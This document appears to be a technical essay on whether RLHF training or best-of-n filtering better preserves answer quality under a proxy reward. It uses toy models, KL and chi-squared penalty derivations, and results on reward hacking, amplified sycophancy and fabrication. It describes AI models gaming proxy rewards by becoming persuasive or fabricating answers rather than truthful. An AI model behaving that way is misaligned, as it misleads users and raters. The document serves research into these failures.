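N stands for everything that raises the score without improving the answer, such as a persuasive tone. N has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is independent of Y. This gives the same distribution of scores and quality as before, including the correlation of 0.6.

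Suppose training can adjust the means of Y and N, and does so by gradient ascent, which takes small steps in whatever direction raises the average score fastest. A unit of Y adds 0.6 to the score and a unit of N adds 0.8, so each step raises the mean of Y by 0.6 for every 0.8 it adds to the mean of N. When the average score reaches 3.24, the mean of Y (quality) is 1.94 and the mean of N is 2.59, the same as with best-of-1,000.

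This changes if one mechanism is easier to train than the other. In the last two rows of the table, the easier mechanism moves four times as far for the same gradient.

| How the average score reaches 3.24 | Average quality |
|---|---|
| Best-of-1,000 | 1.94 |
| Moving the mean of X alone | 0 |
| Gradient ascent on Y and N, equally easy to move | 1.94 |
| Gradient ascent, with N four times as easy to move | 0.67 |
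| Gradient ascent, with Y four times as easy to move | 3.74 |

The second row is also a case of gradient ascent. If the model's adjustable parameters were the mean score and the mean quality, gradient ascent on the average score would change only the mean score. So the same training algorithm, starting from the same distribution of answers, can give an average quality of 0 or 1.94, depending on which internal quantities the weights control.

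One commenter guessed, without much confidence, that RLHF would reinforce both mechanisms, the one for high ratings slightly more, and that the result would not clearly differ from conditioning. The third row is exactly this case. Filtering also favours N over Y here, since N correlates more strongly with the score.

My intuition is that many real cases are closer to the fourth row than the third. A small change to the weights could make a model sound more confident in every answer it writes, while making more of its answers correct may take knowledge or skill that the model doesn't have. But if the base model knows the right answer to many questions and often fails to give it, a small change might fix that, and training on approval could then improve quality more than filtering does.

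### Three submodules competing for control

Sam Marks posted a more detailed toy model, which he had worked out with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas. It starts from the idea that a pretrained model has many capabilities competing to control what it writes. The toy model has three:

- Submodule A tries to be both true and persuasive.
- Submodule B tries to be true, with no effect on persuasiveness.
- Submodule C tries to be persuasive, with no effect on truth.

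For each output, the submodules draw numbers a, b and c from independent normal distributions with means μA, μB and μC and standard deviations σA, σB and σC. The model's parameters are three weights, α, β and γ, which lie between 0 and 1, sum to 1, and determine how much each submodule contributes. The output's truth score T and persuasiveness P are

T = αa + βb

P = αa + γc

P is the proxy reward and T is the true quality, which nobody can measure directly. The two are correlated in the base model because both contain the term αa.

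Filtering selects outputs by P, so we need E[T | P = p], the average truth score of outputs whose persuasiveness is p. For normal variables this is a straight line through the two averages, with a slope equal to the covariance of T and P divided by the variance of P. The only term that T and P share is αa, so their covariance is α²σA². The variance of P is α²σA² + γ²σC². Therefore

slope = α²σA² / (α²σA² + γ²σC²)

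E[T | P = p] = αμA + βμB + slope · (p − αμA − γμC)

The slope is positive whenever A has any weight and its output varies, so selecting more persuasive outputs always gives truer ones on average.

Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the means are 1, 1 and 2, and all three standard deviations are 1. The base model then averages 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 on persuasiveness (P) and 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 on truth (T). The slope is 0.25/0.34, or about 0.74, and the correlation between T and P is about 0.80. The best of 10 samples is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean in persuasiveness, which gives P ≈ 2.0 and T ≈ 1.36.

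Training leaves the submodules as they are and adjusts the weights to maximise average persuasiveness, αμA + γμC. Since C adds 2 per unit of weight and A adds 1, average persuasiveness is highest when C has all the weight. It is then 2, the same as with best-of-10, and every output has a truth score of 0.

Truth starts falling at the first step of gradient ascent. Because the weights must sum to 1, a submodule gains weight only if it adds more persuasiveness per unit of weight than the average of the three. A adds 1, B adds 0 and C adds 2, so the average is 1. A's weight therefore stays at 0.5 while weight moves from B to C. By the time B's weight reaches 0, persuasiveness has risen to 1.5 and truth has fallen to 0.5. The correlation between T and P is still 0.71 at that point, so anyone monitoring it would have seen only a small decline. Weight then moves from A to C until A's weight is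 also 0.

Training does better if persuasion without truth is less effective. Suppose C's mean is 0.8 instead of 2. A now adds the most persuasiveness per unit of weight, so training gives A all the weight, and P and T both average 1. Filtering the base model until its outputs average the same persuasiveness gives a truth score of only 0.89.

| | Average P | Average T |
|---|---|---|
| **C's mean is 2** | | |
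| Base model | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| Best-of-10 | 2.00 | 1.36 |
| Trained model | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| **C's mean is 0.8** | | |
| Base model | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Filtered to the trained model's P | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Trained model | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In this second case, filtering the base model harder would still give a higher truth score than the trained model's, since best-of-3 gives 1.06. But one can also filter the trained model. Every point of persuasiveness it gains in this case is also a point of truth, and best-of-3 from the trained model gives about 1.85 for both.

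Even in this favourable case, B at first loses weight faster than A gains it, so the average truth score falls from 0.70 to about 0.63 before climbing to 1. Someone who stopped training early would wrongly conclude that more training would make the model less truthful.

### Effects on the score and correlations with it

Training and filtering give different results because they depend on different properties of the submodules. The gradient of average persuasiveness, meaning how much it changes per unit of each weight, is (μA, 0, μC), so it doesn't depend on the standard deviations. The slope for filtering depends on the standard deviations and the weights, but not on the means.

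For example, suppose C always outputs exactly 2. Differences in persuasiveness between outputs then come entirely from A, so filtering selects only on A, and best-of-10 gives a truth score of about 1.47. Training still gives all the weight to C, because C still contributes the most. Marks's general point is roughly that reinforcement learning amplifies a capability according to its causal effect on reward, while filtering depends only on the capability's correlation with reward.

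We can compare the effects of a small amount of each method on average truth:

change from a small training step ∝ (gradient of average P) · (gradient of average T)

change from slight filtering ∝ covariance of T and P

The dot in the first line means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding the results. Slight filtering here means keeping each output with a probability that rises a little with its score. The covariance can be positive while the dot product of the gradients is negative, and then filtering increases truth while training reduces it. For example, when C's mean is 2, the covariance is 0.25. After accounting for the weights summing to 1, and leaving out a matching correction that doesn't affect the result, the gradients are (0, −1, 1) for persuasiveness and (1, 1, 0) for truth, so their dot product is −1.

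Training can discard something good without any pressure against it, as happens with B. B adds nothing to persuasiveness, so its entry in the uncorrected gradient is 0. It loses its weight only because shifting that weight to other submodules raises the score. Filtering keeps B's contribution, which accounts for 0.2 of the 1.36 points of truth from best-of-10.

A training run in *Better Call Reward* (2026) resembles the case in which C takes over. The run trained a legal reasoning model on a proxy reward for surface features of its answers, and all of those features moved in the rewarded direction. The proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed close to zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. *Better Call Reward* attributes this to correctness having become irrelevant to the gradient. However, the correlation between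 the two rewards hovered around zero during the run, so the run is better evidence that training can raise a proxy without improving quality than that it can break an existing link. The result also doesn't establish that filtering with the same proxy would have done better.

Marks pointed out that if we actually wanted persuasiveness, training would be a more efficient way to get it than filtering. When C's mean is 2, filtering needs only ten samples per answer to match the trained model's persuasiveness. When the mean is 4, it needs more than 10,000, and when the mean is 5, several million. Marks estimated that the number grows roughly as the exponential of μC². The filtered answers would be much truer, but generating that many samples for each one would be impractical.

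### Is the trade-off built in?

Paul Christiano, a co-author of early work on RLHF for deep networks, objected that the model in this example cannot produce the distribution that filtering gives. The weights must sum to 1, so the model can increase truth and persuasiveness together only up to a point. Filtering avoids this limit by generating many samples and picking the best. In Christiano's view, the example compares a model with limited capabilities to the same model with many attempts, which is a less interesting difference than the one davidad had in mind.

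To check how much the fixed budget matters, we can let each weight vary freely between 0 and 1. Training then raises both α and γ to 1. B's weight doesn't affect persuasiveness, so we can assume it stays at 0.2. With C's mean back at 2, the trained model has an average persuasiveness of 3 and a truth score of 1.2. This is better than the base model's 0.7, so the collapse to zero depended on the fixed budget. But best-of-1,000 from the base model still does better, with a truth score of 2.1 at almost the same persuasiveness.

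Marks replied that the example contains three separate limits: which distributions the architecture can represent, which capabilities the base model has, and how much control each capability can have at once. Dropping the requirement that the weights sum to 1 would not remove the first limit, because no setting of the three weights reproduces the filtered distribution. He was most nervous about the third limit. He had no idea how far the capabilities of real models trade off against each other, and he recognised that assuming a trade-off leads almost directly to the conclusion that training sacrifices truth while filtering can improve both truth and the proxy reward. He also noted that if the weights need not sum to 1, the result depends on details such as weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks weights towards zero and would gradually remove B's contribution.

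The example's main weakness seems to be that it applies a single set of weights to every output. This rules out a model that is honest on one prompt and persuasive on another, or that finds wording that is both, as a well-trained model might. Some competition between behaviours is still unavoidable, since an answer can't both admit ignorance and confidently assert a made-up fact.

### When filtering fails too

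Jenner originally objected to davidad that strong enough filtering also destroys correlations. He suggested that filtering may only seem safer because people almost never filter hard enough to please raters as much as a fine-tuned model does. He cited an example from *Goodhart Taxonomy* in which score and quality are correlated normal variables, but no answer can lie outside a large circle centred on the average.

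If score and quality have a correlation of 0.6 and the circle has a radius of 5, average quality rises with the score to a peak of about 2.1, at a score of about 3.8. Above that score, the circle excludes the best answers, so average quality falls, reaching 0 at the maximum score of 5. It takes roughly 10,000 samples to get to the peak, so moderate filtering would never get to the scores where quality falls.

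davidad replied that the realistic shape is closer to a rectangle than a circle. He expected some answers with the highest possible approval to be as useful as any answer can be, even though other answers with the same approval are useless. Extremal failure would then not arise, except for truths that humans simply can't be convinced of, and he thought those would matter little for the near-term use he had in mind, which was getting help with alignment research. He was not very optimistic about filtering as a complete solution either.

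Jenner wasn't fully persuaded. Raters might prefer simple answers because they feel more confident when judging them, and the simplest answer that looks good might usually be false. The answers raters approved of most would then be bad with either training or filtering, and any extra harm from training would hardly matter in practice. He thought the key question was how much selection pressure people would need to apply.

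The rectangle also leaves out how common the good answers are. For filtering to work, it isn't enough that some top-scoring answers are excellent. They also have to make up a large enough share of the top-scoring answers that the base model produces. An example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows what can happen otherwise. A base model has three possible outputs:

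| Output | Probability | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

Score and quality correlate at about 0.88 because the third output is so rare. The paper uses the example to explain how RLHF can fail, but best-of-n fails on it too. Average quality rises from 0.74 with one sample to 0.84 with four, as the first output replaces the second. It then falls as the third output becomes more likely to appear among the samples. From 19 samples onwards, the returned answer is worse on average than an unfiltered one, and with 100 samples the average quality is 0.47.

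*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) formally defines this pattern as one where, past some strength of selection, the true reward falls while the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising. In the example, no mechanism has changed and each score indicates the same quality as it did at the start, but the correlation was a poor guide to quality at the highest scores.

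Shlegeris asked whether extremal failure was any worse for reinforcement learning than for conditioning, and davidad agreed that it wasn't. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, expected it to be worse for conditioning. He argued that reinforcement learning can reach a high score by changing the causal mechanisms, whereas conditioning has to sample more and more extreme outputs. The three-submodule model behaves this way. With C's mean at 2, the trained model reaches a persuasiveness of 2 with ordinary draws from C. The filtered outputs reach it with unusually high draws from both A and C, and the average draw from A is about 2.3 instead of 1. If very high values of a stopped corresponding to truth, this would make the filtered outputs less truthful but would not affect the trained model's outputs, which have already lost their truthfulness.

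Shah mostly doubted that causal and extremal failures should be treated as mutually exclusive. His doubt seems reasonable, because a weight update can push outputs into a range that the base model almost never reached, and the resulting failure would be both causal and extremal.

Marks was sceptical that his model explains the failures people had observed in RLHF. In his model, filtering harder always increases true quality, but in practice filtering too hard with best-of-n can reduce it, so at least some of the observed failures must have another cause. Both causes could be at work, in which case training should produce worse answers than filtering at the same proxy score whenever there is an easier way to raise the score than improving the answer.

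## Does a penalty for drifting from the original model remove the difference?

In the comments on *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), the post that started the exchange, Buck Shlegeris answered davidad by calculating what happens when training penalizes a model for its KL divergence from the base model. The model ends up with the base model's distribution of answers, except that answers the rater likes become more likely. As far as Shlegeris could tell, this causes no more causal Goodhart than best-of-n does, but he asked for a second opinion. The penalty seemed unprincipled to him, and he would have preferred an argument that didn't rely on it.

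The calculation is right for ideal training, in which the model can take on any distribution of answers and reaches the best distribution. Real training can fall short of this in several ways, some of which restore the difference between training and filtering.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a given prompt, suppose training maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here E_π is an average over the policy's outputs and β is the price, in points of reward, of one nat of divergence. If π can be any distribution at all, the best choice is

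π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why no other policy does better, solve the first equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels π₀ and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so J is highest when π = π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and notes that it is mathematically the same as the proof behind variational inference, a standard method of approximate Bayesian statistics.

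Suppose a base model doesn't know the answer to a question. It admits this 80% of the time and makes up an answer the other 20%. The rater gives 0 to an admission and 1 to a fabrication. With β = 1, the fabrication's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.2e ≈ 0.54, while the admission's weight stays at 0.8. Dividing by the total of 1.34 gives the fabrication a probability of 40%. That probability is 65% with β = 0.5 and approaches 100% as β approaches 0.

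In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the base model as a prior and exp(r/β) as the strength of the evidence for each output. In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, exp(r) equals that probability, and the optimum is the base model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

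A filter can produce the same distribution. In the two-output example, it would keep every fabrication and keep each admission with probability 1/e, or about 37%. Fabrications would then make up 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 · 0.37) ≈ 40% of the answers it keeps. Korbak and colleagues describe filtering and KL-penalised training as two ways of approximating the same target. Without the penalty, the best policy instead puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward measures people's preferences perfectly.

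The factor exp(r/β) depends on an output only through its score, so the optimum is a reweighting of the base model by score. Two answers with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the share of good answers at any given score stays the same. Filtering also preserves this share, and training with a KL penalty does too if it reaches the optimum.

The formula also doesn't depend on how the model computes its answers. One base model might have separate circuits for truth and approval, and another might be a lookup table. If each output has the same probability under both models, ideal training turns them into the same policy, so Jenner's claim that training could strengthen one mechanism more than the other cannot apply there.

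### How much does a behaviour change?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what such reweighting does to any measurable behaviour. Let g(y) be a number describing an output, such as 1 if the answer is made up and 0 if it isn't. Their first theorem, rewritten with β as the price of divergence (they use β for its inverse), is

E_π\*[g] − E_π₀[g] = Cov_π₀(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

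The covariance is over the base model's outputs, so a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the outputs that show it have a higher average exponentiated score than the rest. In the two-output example, the covariance is 0.2 · 0.8 · (e − 1) ≈ 0.275. Dividing by 1.34 gives an increase of about 0.20, so fabrications rise from 20% to about 40%.

For a yes-or-no behaviour with base probability p, the formula contains the factor p(1 − p), so a base model that almost never does something changes little unless the scores differ enormously. If the base model made things up once in 1,000 answers, the same reward and penalty would raise the rate only to about 2.7 in 1,000.

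The second theorem covers weak optimisation, meaning a large β. The change is then approximately

Cov_π₀(g, r) / β

With β = 10, this gives 0.16/10 = 0.016, and the exact increase is 0.0165. By the theorem, if this covariance is positive on average over the prompts, any sufficiently weak optimisation makes the behaviour more common. For a yes-or-no behaviour on one prompt, the covariance is positive when answers with the behaviour score higher on average than answers without it.

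The third theorem covers best-of-n. Let U(y) be the fraction of the base model's outputs that score no higher than y. The change in the behaviour is

n · Cov_π₀(g, Uⁿ⁻¹)

This holds when no two outputs have the same score, so we break ties at random to apply it to the two-output example. Fabrications then fill the top fifth of the ranking, with an average U of 0.9, and admissions fill the rest, with an average of 0.4. For n = 2, the change is 2 · 0.16 · (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.16, which raises the share of fabrications from 20% to 36%. A direct calculation gives the same answer, since the chance that at least one of two samples is a fabrication is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36.

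Every formula is a covariance under the base model. Marks's toy model gave the same result for slight filtering but not for training. Training reduced truth to 0 in that model, whereas an ideal KL-penalised policy with the same average persuasiveness would have an average truth score of about 1.36, which matches best-of-10.

Even with the penalty, weak and strong optimisation can push a behaviour in opposite directions. Suppose half of a model's answers correct a user's mistake and score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 99 in 100 of those score 0 while the remaining one scores 10. Agreeing answers have the lower average score, so with β = 10 their share falls slightly, from 50% to 48%. With β = 1 it rises to 99%, because weighting the rare high-scoring answers by exp(10) makes them most of the output. Best-of-n also reverses, returning an agreeing answer about 5% of the time with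 10 samples and 99% of the time with 1,000.

Ideal training and best-of-n also produce different policies. Best-of-n has the same KL divergence on every prompt, while KL-penalised training diverges more on prompts where scores vary more. If scores are normally distributed, a prompt with twice the standard deviation gets four times the divergence. Shlegeris accepted this difference but thought one couldn't predict which policy would have lower true quality at a given level of reward without further assumptions about how scores and true quality are jointly distributed.

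### The price of each route

In Jenner's example of a score X and a quality Y with a correlation of 0.6, raising the average score by a and the average quality by q, without changing anything else, has a KL divergence of

½ · [ a² + (q − 0.6a)² / 0.64 ]

The first term penalizes raising the score at all. The second penalizes leaving the base model's regression line, on which quality rises by 0.6 for each point of score. The table applies both terms to several ways of reaching an average score of 3.24.

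| Route to an average score of 3.24 | Average quality | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving X and Y along the regression line | 1.94 | 5.25 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1.94 | 5.91 |
| Gradient ascent, noise four times as easy to move as quality | 0.67 | 6.53 |
| Gradient ascent, quality four times as easy to move as noise | 3.74 | 7.76 |
| Moving X alone | 0 | 8.20 |

Raising X alone requires a large KL divergence because it produces combinations of score and quality that are very rare in the base model. Among base-model answers of average quality, scores have a standard deviation of only 0.8, so a score of 3.24 is more than four standard deviations out. Ideal KL-penalised training multiplies the base distribution by exp(X/β), which moves the average score to 1/β and the average quality to 0.6/β. With β ≈ 0.31, the average score reaches about 3.24 and quality rises with it. No other distribution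 reaches that average score with a smaller KL divergence from the base model.

In the fourth row, training would have improved quality far more than filtering, but the penalty for it is 2.5 nats larger. A KL penalty pulls the model back towards the base model's relationship between score and quality, whether departing from that relationship would have made the answers worse or better.

In real training runs, we can't tell which route a model took from the shape of the curve of reward against KL divergence. Korbak and colleagues mention an earlier finding that average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during RLHF, and say that the Bayesian view doesn't yet explain it. In the Gaussian example, ideal training has this property, with a = √(2 · KL), but so does moving X alone, with a = 0.8 · √(2 · KL).

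### When training misses the ideal

If the model's weights can move only X, a penalty with β ≈ 0.31 makes training stop sooner, at an average score of about 2.07, but quality stays at 0.

Christiano thought that, with a KL penalty, this kind of mismatch could arise only if the model was limited in what it could represent. Marks's toy model has such a limit. Marks doubted that real networks could match the reweighted distribution well either, because multiplying a pretrained model's distribution by an exponential of the reward seemed likely to give "a kinda crazy distribution". He noted, though, that treating a network as a set of fixed capabilities fits poorly with the usual view of networks as flexible function approximators.

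A language model may fail to match the ideal policy because it writes one token at a time. To match it, the model must adjust each token's probability by the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the answer could continue, which requires predicting the final score from a partial answer. The first sentence of a long proof shows whether the tone is confident, but often not whether the proof will be correct. A model that can't predict which beginnings lead to correct proofs can still learn to sound confident, and will then gain more of its score from tone than the ideal policy would.

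Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, because it scores finished answers. Shapira and colleagues point out that their formula for best-of-n describes the actual procedure, while their formula for training describes an ideal limit. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm for RLHF, approaches that limit only near convergence and with a sufficiently expressive model.

The penalty's effect also depends on its weight. davidad observed that a weight of zero, or of 10⁻¹⁰, would do nothing against causal Goodhart, while a weight of 10¹⁰ would stop the model responding to feedback at all. He expected developers to face a trade-off between helpfulness and protection. Chan replied that anyone who filters faces the same trade-off when choosing a threshold. Chan is right about ideal training, where a weaker penalty just means a stronger reweighting.

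If developers stop training before it reaches the optimum, though, a weak penalty may hardly affect which route the model takes. Moving X alone to 3.24 takes the model 2.95 nats further from the original than following the regression line does. The penalty for that extra distance is 0.91 points of reward when β = 0.31, but only 0.03 when β = 0.01. With a penalty that small, the route may depend mostly on which quantities are easiest to change.

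davidad's other worry was about the path that gradient descent takes. In principle, one could first require the score to exceed a threshold and then minimise the KL divergence, which would be equivalent to conditioning. He expected the model to have collapsed onto a few high-scoring outputs before the penalty started to act. Chan's answer was to increase the penalty. That should help if it happens early enough, but a collapse is hard to reverse because training estimates the reward and the penalty from the model's own samples. If a model makes something up in 9,999 of every 10,000 answers, training rarely gets an honest admission to reinforce.

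PPO also penalizes the change at each step, and davidad had at first thought this was the only KL penalty in RLHF. Because this penalty measures divergence from the previous policy, not the base model, many small steps can still add up to a large drift. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which otherwise endorses the Bayesian reading, reports that training with an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as training without one and stopping at the same divergence. Perhaps ordinary training already gains reward with close to the least possible divergence, or perhaps the penalty is too weak to change how the model gains it.

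### Rare answers with enormous scores

Even ideal training with a KL penalty can give bad results when the proxy reward has huge upward errors. Chan agreed with Shlegeris's calculation except in this case. He imagined a million normal sentences with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. If we keep only sentences that score above 99, the adversarial one turns up about once in 10,000 times. With a KL penalty, he thought it would be very hard, if not impossible, to choose a penalty weight that optimised the reward without producing the adversarial sentence over and over.

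The formula for π\* supports his claim. If all the sentences start out equally likely, the adversarial one takes up half of the output once β falls to about 7,200. At that point the normal sentences have improved by only about 0.12 points on average. If β falls much further, the adversarial sentence takes up almost all of the output. A stronger penalty would suppress it but leave almost no improvement. Clipping all rewards at 100 would solve the problem, but someone would have to know to set the limit there.

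Best-of-n avoids this because it uses only the ranking of the scores and makes no output more than n times as likely as it is under the base model. Chan also mentioned *quantilizers*, which sample at random from the top 1/t of the base model's outputs. A quantilizer's expected harm is at most t times the base model's, for any measure of harm. KL-penalised training also has a robustness guarantee, but only for true rewards close enough to the proxy.

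Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the same problem in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, but with many rare errors instead of one. They write the score as true quality plus an error. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the score is heavy-tailed, the constant Z is infinite for every β, so the penalised objective has no maximum, however strong the penalty.

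Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can then reach any average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Suppose, for example, that errors exceed x with probability 1/x³, for x of at least 1. A policy copies the base model, except that 1% of its answers have errors above 1,000. Only one in a billion base-model answers has an error that large. The policy's average score is about 15 higher than the base model's, but its KL divergence is only 0.15 nats. If instead one answer in 100,000 has an error above a million, the average score still rises by about 15, and the divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. If the score were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the same increase would require a divergence of 150 nats. Nearly all of this policy's answers are ordinary base-model answers, so average quality has barely changed. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*.

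Filtering also fails at high enough thresholds if the error is heavy-tailed, independent of quality, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the answers above it then falls back to the base model's average. If the error is instead independent and light-tailed enough, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit as the filtering threshold rises or the KL penalty weakens. In these limits, the tail of the error matters more than the choice between training and filtering.

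Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy-tailed scores. Scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked approximately normal. Scores for random tokens also looked approximately normal on the smaller model but were ambiguous on the larger one. The researchers also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored highly. A policy that used the highest-scoring sequence they found in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of reward, far less than filtering could gain at the same divergence. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences, so heavy tails could still exist in these models.

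Light tails don't guarantee success, because real errors probably aren't independent of quality. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under strong optimisation, and Kwa and colleagues think such dependence is the likely explanation. In one of their examples, quality is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score is exact except for answers with quality between −1 and 1, where it has random error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from these middling answers, so average quality never rises far above 1, however hard one filters. (They give its limit as 0, but a high score still favours the best of the middling answers, which makes the limit 1.)

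Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine dependence between goal and error more generally. When both are normal and the goal varies more than the error, selecting for higher scores keeps raising the goal, whatever the correlation between them. However, the correlation between score and goal among the selected cases approaches zero as selection gets stricter. In Jenner's example, it falls from 0.6 to about 0.2 among answers scoring above 3, though their average quality is nearly 2. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this *benign* Goodhart, and it is another reason not to treat a falling correlation as harmful in itself.

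The outcome is much worse in their heavy-tailed example. The goal averages 1 overall, and the largest errors tend to occur when it is small. In one version, the goal averages about 0.0001 among cases scoring above 100. Filtering is worse here than doing nothing, even though it changes no mechanism.

### A bound for imperfect training

The covariance formulas apply only to policies that reach the ideal. Laidlaw and colleagues give a weaker guarantee that holds for any policy, provided it never produces outputs that are impossible under the base policy. It builds on their definition of a proxy, which requires a positive correlation, ρ, with the true reward under the base policy. With both gains in units of the base policy's standard deviations, the bound is

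gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) · [ gain in proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ]

The *chi-squared divergence*, χ², is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over the new policy's outputs. The bound comes from splitting the standardised proxy into ρ times the true reward and a remainder, which has variance 1 − ρ² under the base policy. A policy with divergence χ² can change the average of any quantity by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under the base policy, so the remainder can contribute at most √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) to the gain in the proxy. Any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

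For small changes, the bound distinguishes Jenner's two routes without information about the model's mechanisms. Raising the score by 0.1 along the regression line improves quality by 0.06, and the bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.033. If X alone moves by 0.1, quality doesn't improve, and the bound is just below 0. For large changes, the bound is useless. At a score increase of 3.24 along the regression line, χ² is about 36,000, and the bound allows quality to fall by nearly 250 standard deviations.

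Subtracting the square-root term as a penalty gives a training objective that can't lead to reward hacking if training maximises it, because keeping the base policy already guarantees a change of at least 0. It doesn't guarantee an improvement, though. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which another policy would improve both rewards but the bound never rises above 0. Setting the right penalty also requires knowing ρ, so developers need some measurements of true quality on the base policy's outputs.

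They prefer chi-squared (χ²) to KL because it penalizes making rare outputs more likely much more heavily. If training makes an output 1,000 times as likely, each use of it adds log 1,000 ≈ 6.9 to the average that defines KL divergence, but 999 to the average that defines χ². A chi-squared penalty also blocks the trick with heavy-tailed errors, as long as the score has a finite variance. When the policy with errors above 1,000 switched to rarer errors above a million, its KL divergence fell from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, but its χ² rose from about 100,000 to 100 million. The ideal policy under a chi-squared penalty still reweights the base model's outputs, but the weights grow linearly with the score instead of exponentially.

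Laidlaw and colleagues also argue that the penalty should cover the situations a policy reaches as well as the actions it takes. In a simulation of insulin treatment, giving slightly less insulin at each step looked like a small change but eventually took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Only penalties that included situations improved on the base policy there. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but they can differ greatly for a model that acts over many steps.

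The RLHF experiment used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. The base model had a true reward of 16.37, and training with no penalty reduced it to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty raised it to 16.81, and training with the best chi-squared penalty raised it to 16.94. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between training runs with the KL penalty, so the experiment is much better evidence for using a penalty than for choosing chi-squared. For each penalty, the comparison also used the weight that gave the highest true reward, which developers can't usually measure so freely.

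## How do training and filtering compare in experiments?

Real training can fall short of the ideal, so whether it gives worse answers than filtering at the same proxy reward is partly an empirical question. Answering it requires measuring the true quality of a huge number of answers, and people are too slow and expensive for that. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model in place of the human rater.

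### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues call the stand-in the *gold* reward model. It had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold score. Their main training runs had no KL penalty, which makes those runs a good test of davidad's argument, because Shlegeris's reply to it relied on the penalty.

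With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the base model's gold score to 0, Gao and colleagues found that two simple curves fitted the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, α measures how fast quality improves at first, and β measures how fast the improvement wears off. The second curve is probably wrong very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula came from data up to n = 1,000 and correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

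According to these formulas, best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and loses its whole gain at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and loses its whole gain at about 7.4 times the divergence. If best-of-n peaked at 1,000 samples, losing the whole gain would take about 50 billion samples, which nobody would draw by accident. Reinforcement learning has no comparable limit, because a training run can keep going.

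Larger proxy reward models helped mainly by delaying the fall in true quality. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was about the same for every size of reward model, while β shrank as the models grew. The position of the peak depends exponentially on α/β, so a small change in β can move it a lot. Raising α/β from 2.5 to 3, for example, moves the peak from 20 nats to 55.

Developers can also delay the fall by collecting new comparisons during training and updating the reward model. If they do this k times at equal intervals, and α and β stay the same, the second formula gives

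gold score = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k)

The extra term reduces the damage that β describes but does not improve α. Gao and colleagues attribute that damage mostly to extremal failure and the shortfall in α to regressional failure, though they say causal failure would look much the same in their experiments. We therefore can't tell from the fitted curves how much of the shortfall comes from noise and how much from features, such as length, that raise the score without improving the answer.

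### Equal KL or equal score?

At the same KL divergence, filtering with best-of-n improved quality more than reinforcement learning when divergence was low and damaged it more when divergence was high. This apparent difference mostly reflects how the two methods accumulate divergence. It grows only with log n in best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning without a penalty.

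Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. At first, reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score.

Both sides of the exchange under Buck Shlegeris's post could cite this result. We would expect the early gap if training gets more of its score from things other than quality than filtering does. But the two curves have a similar shape, and training's higher peak is hard to reconcile with the view that training is simply the worse way to reach a high score.

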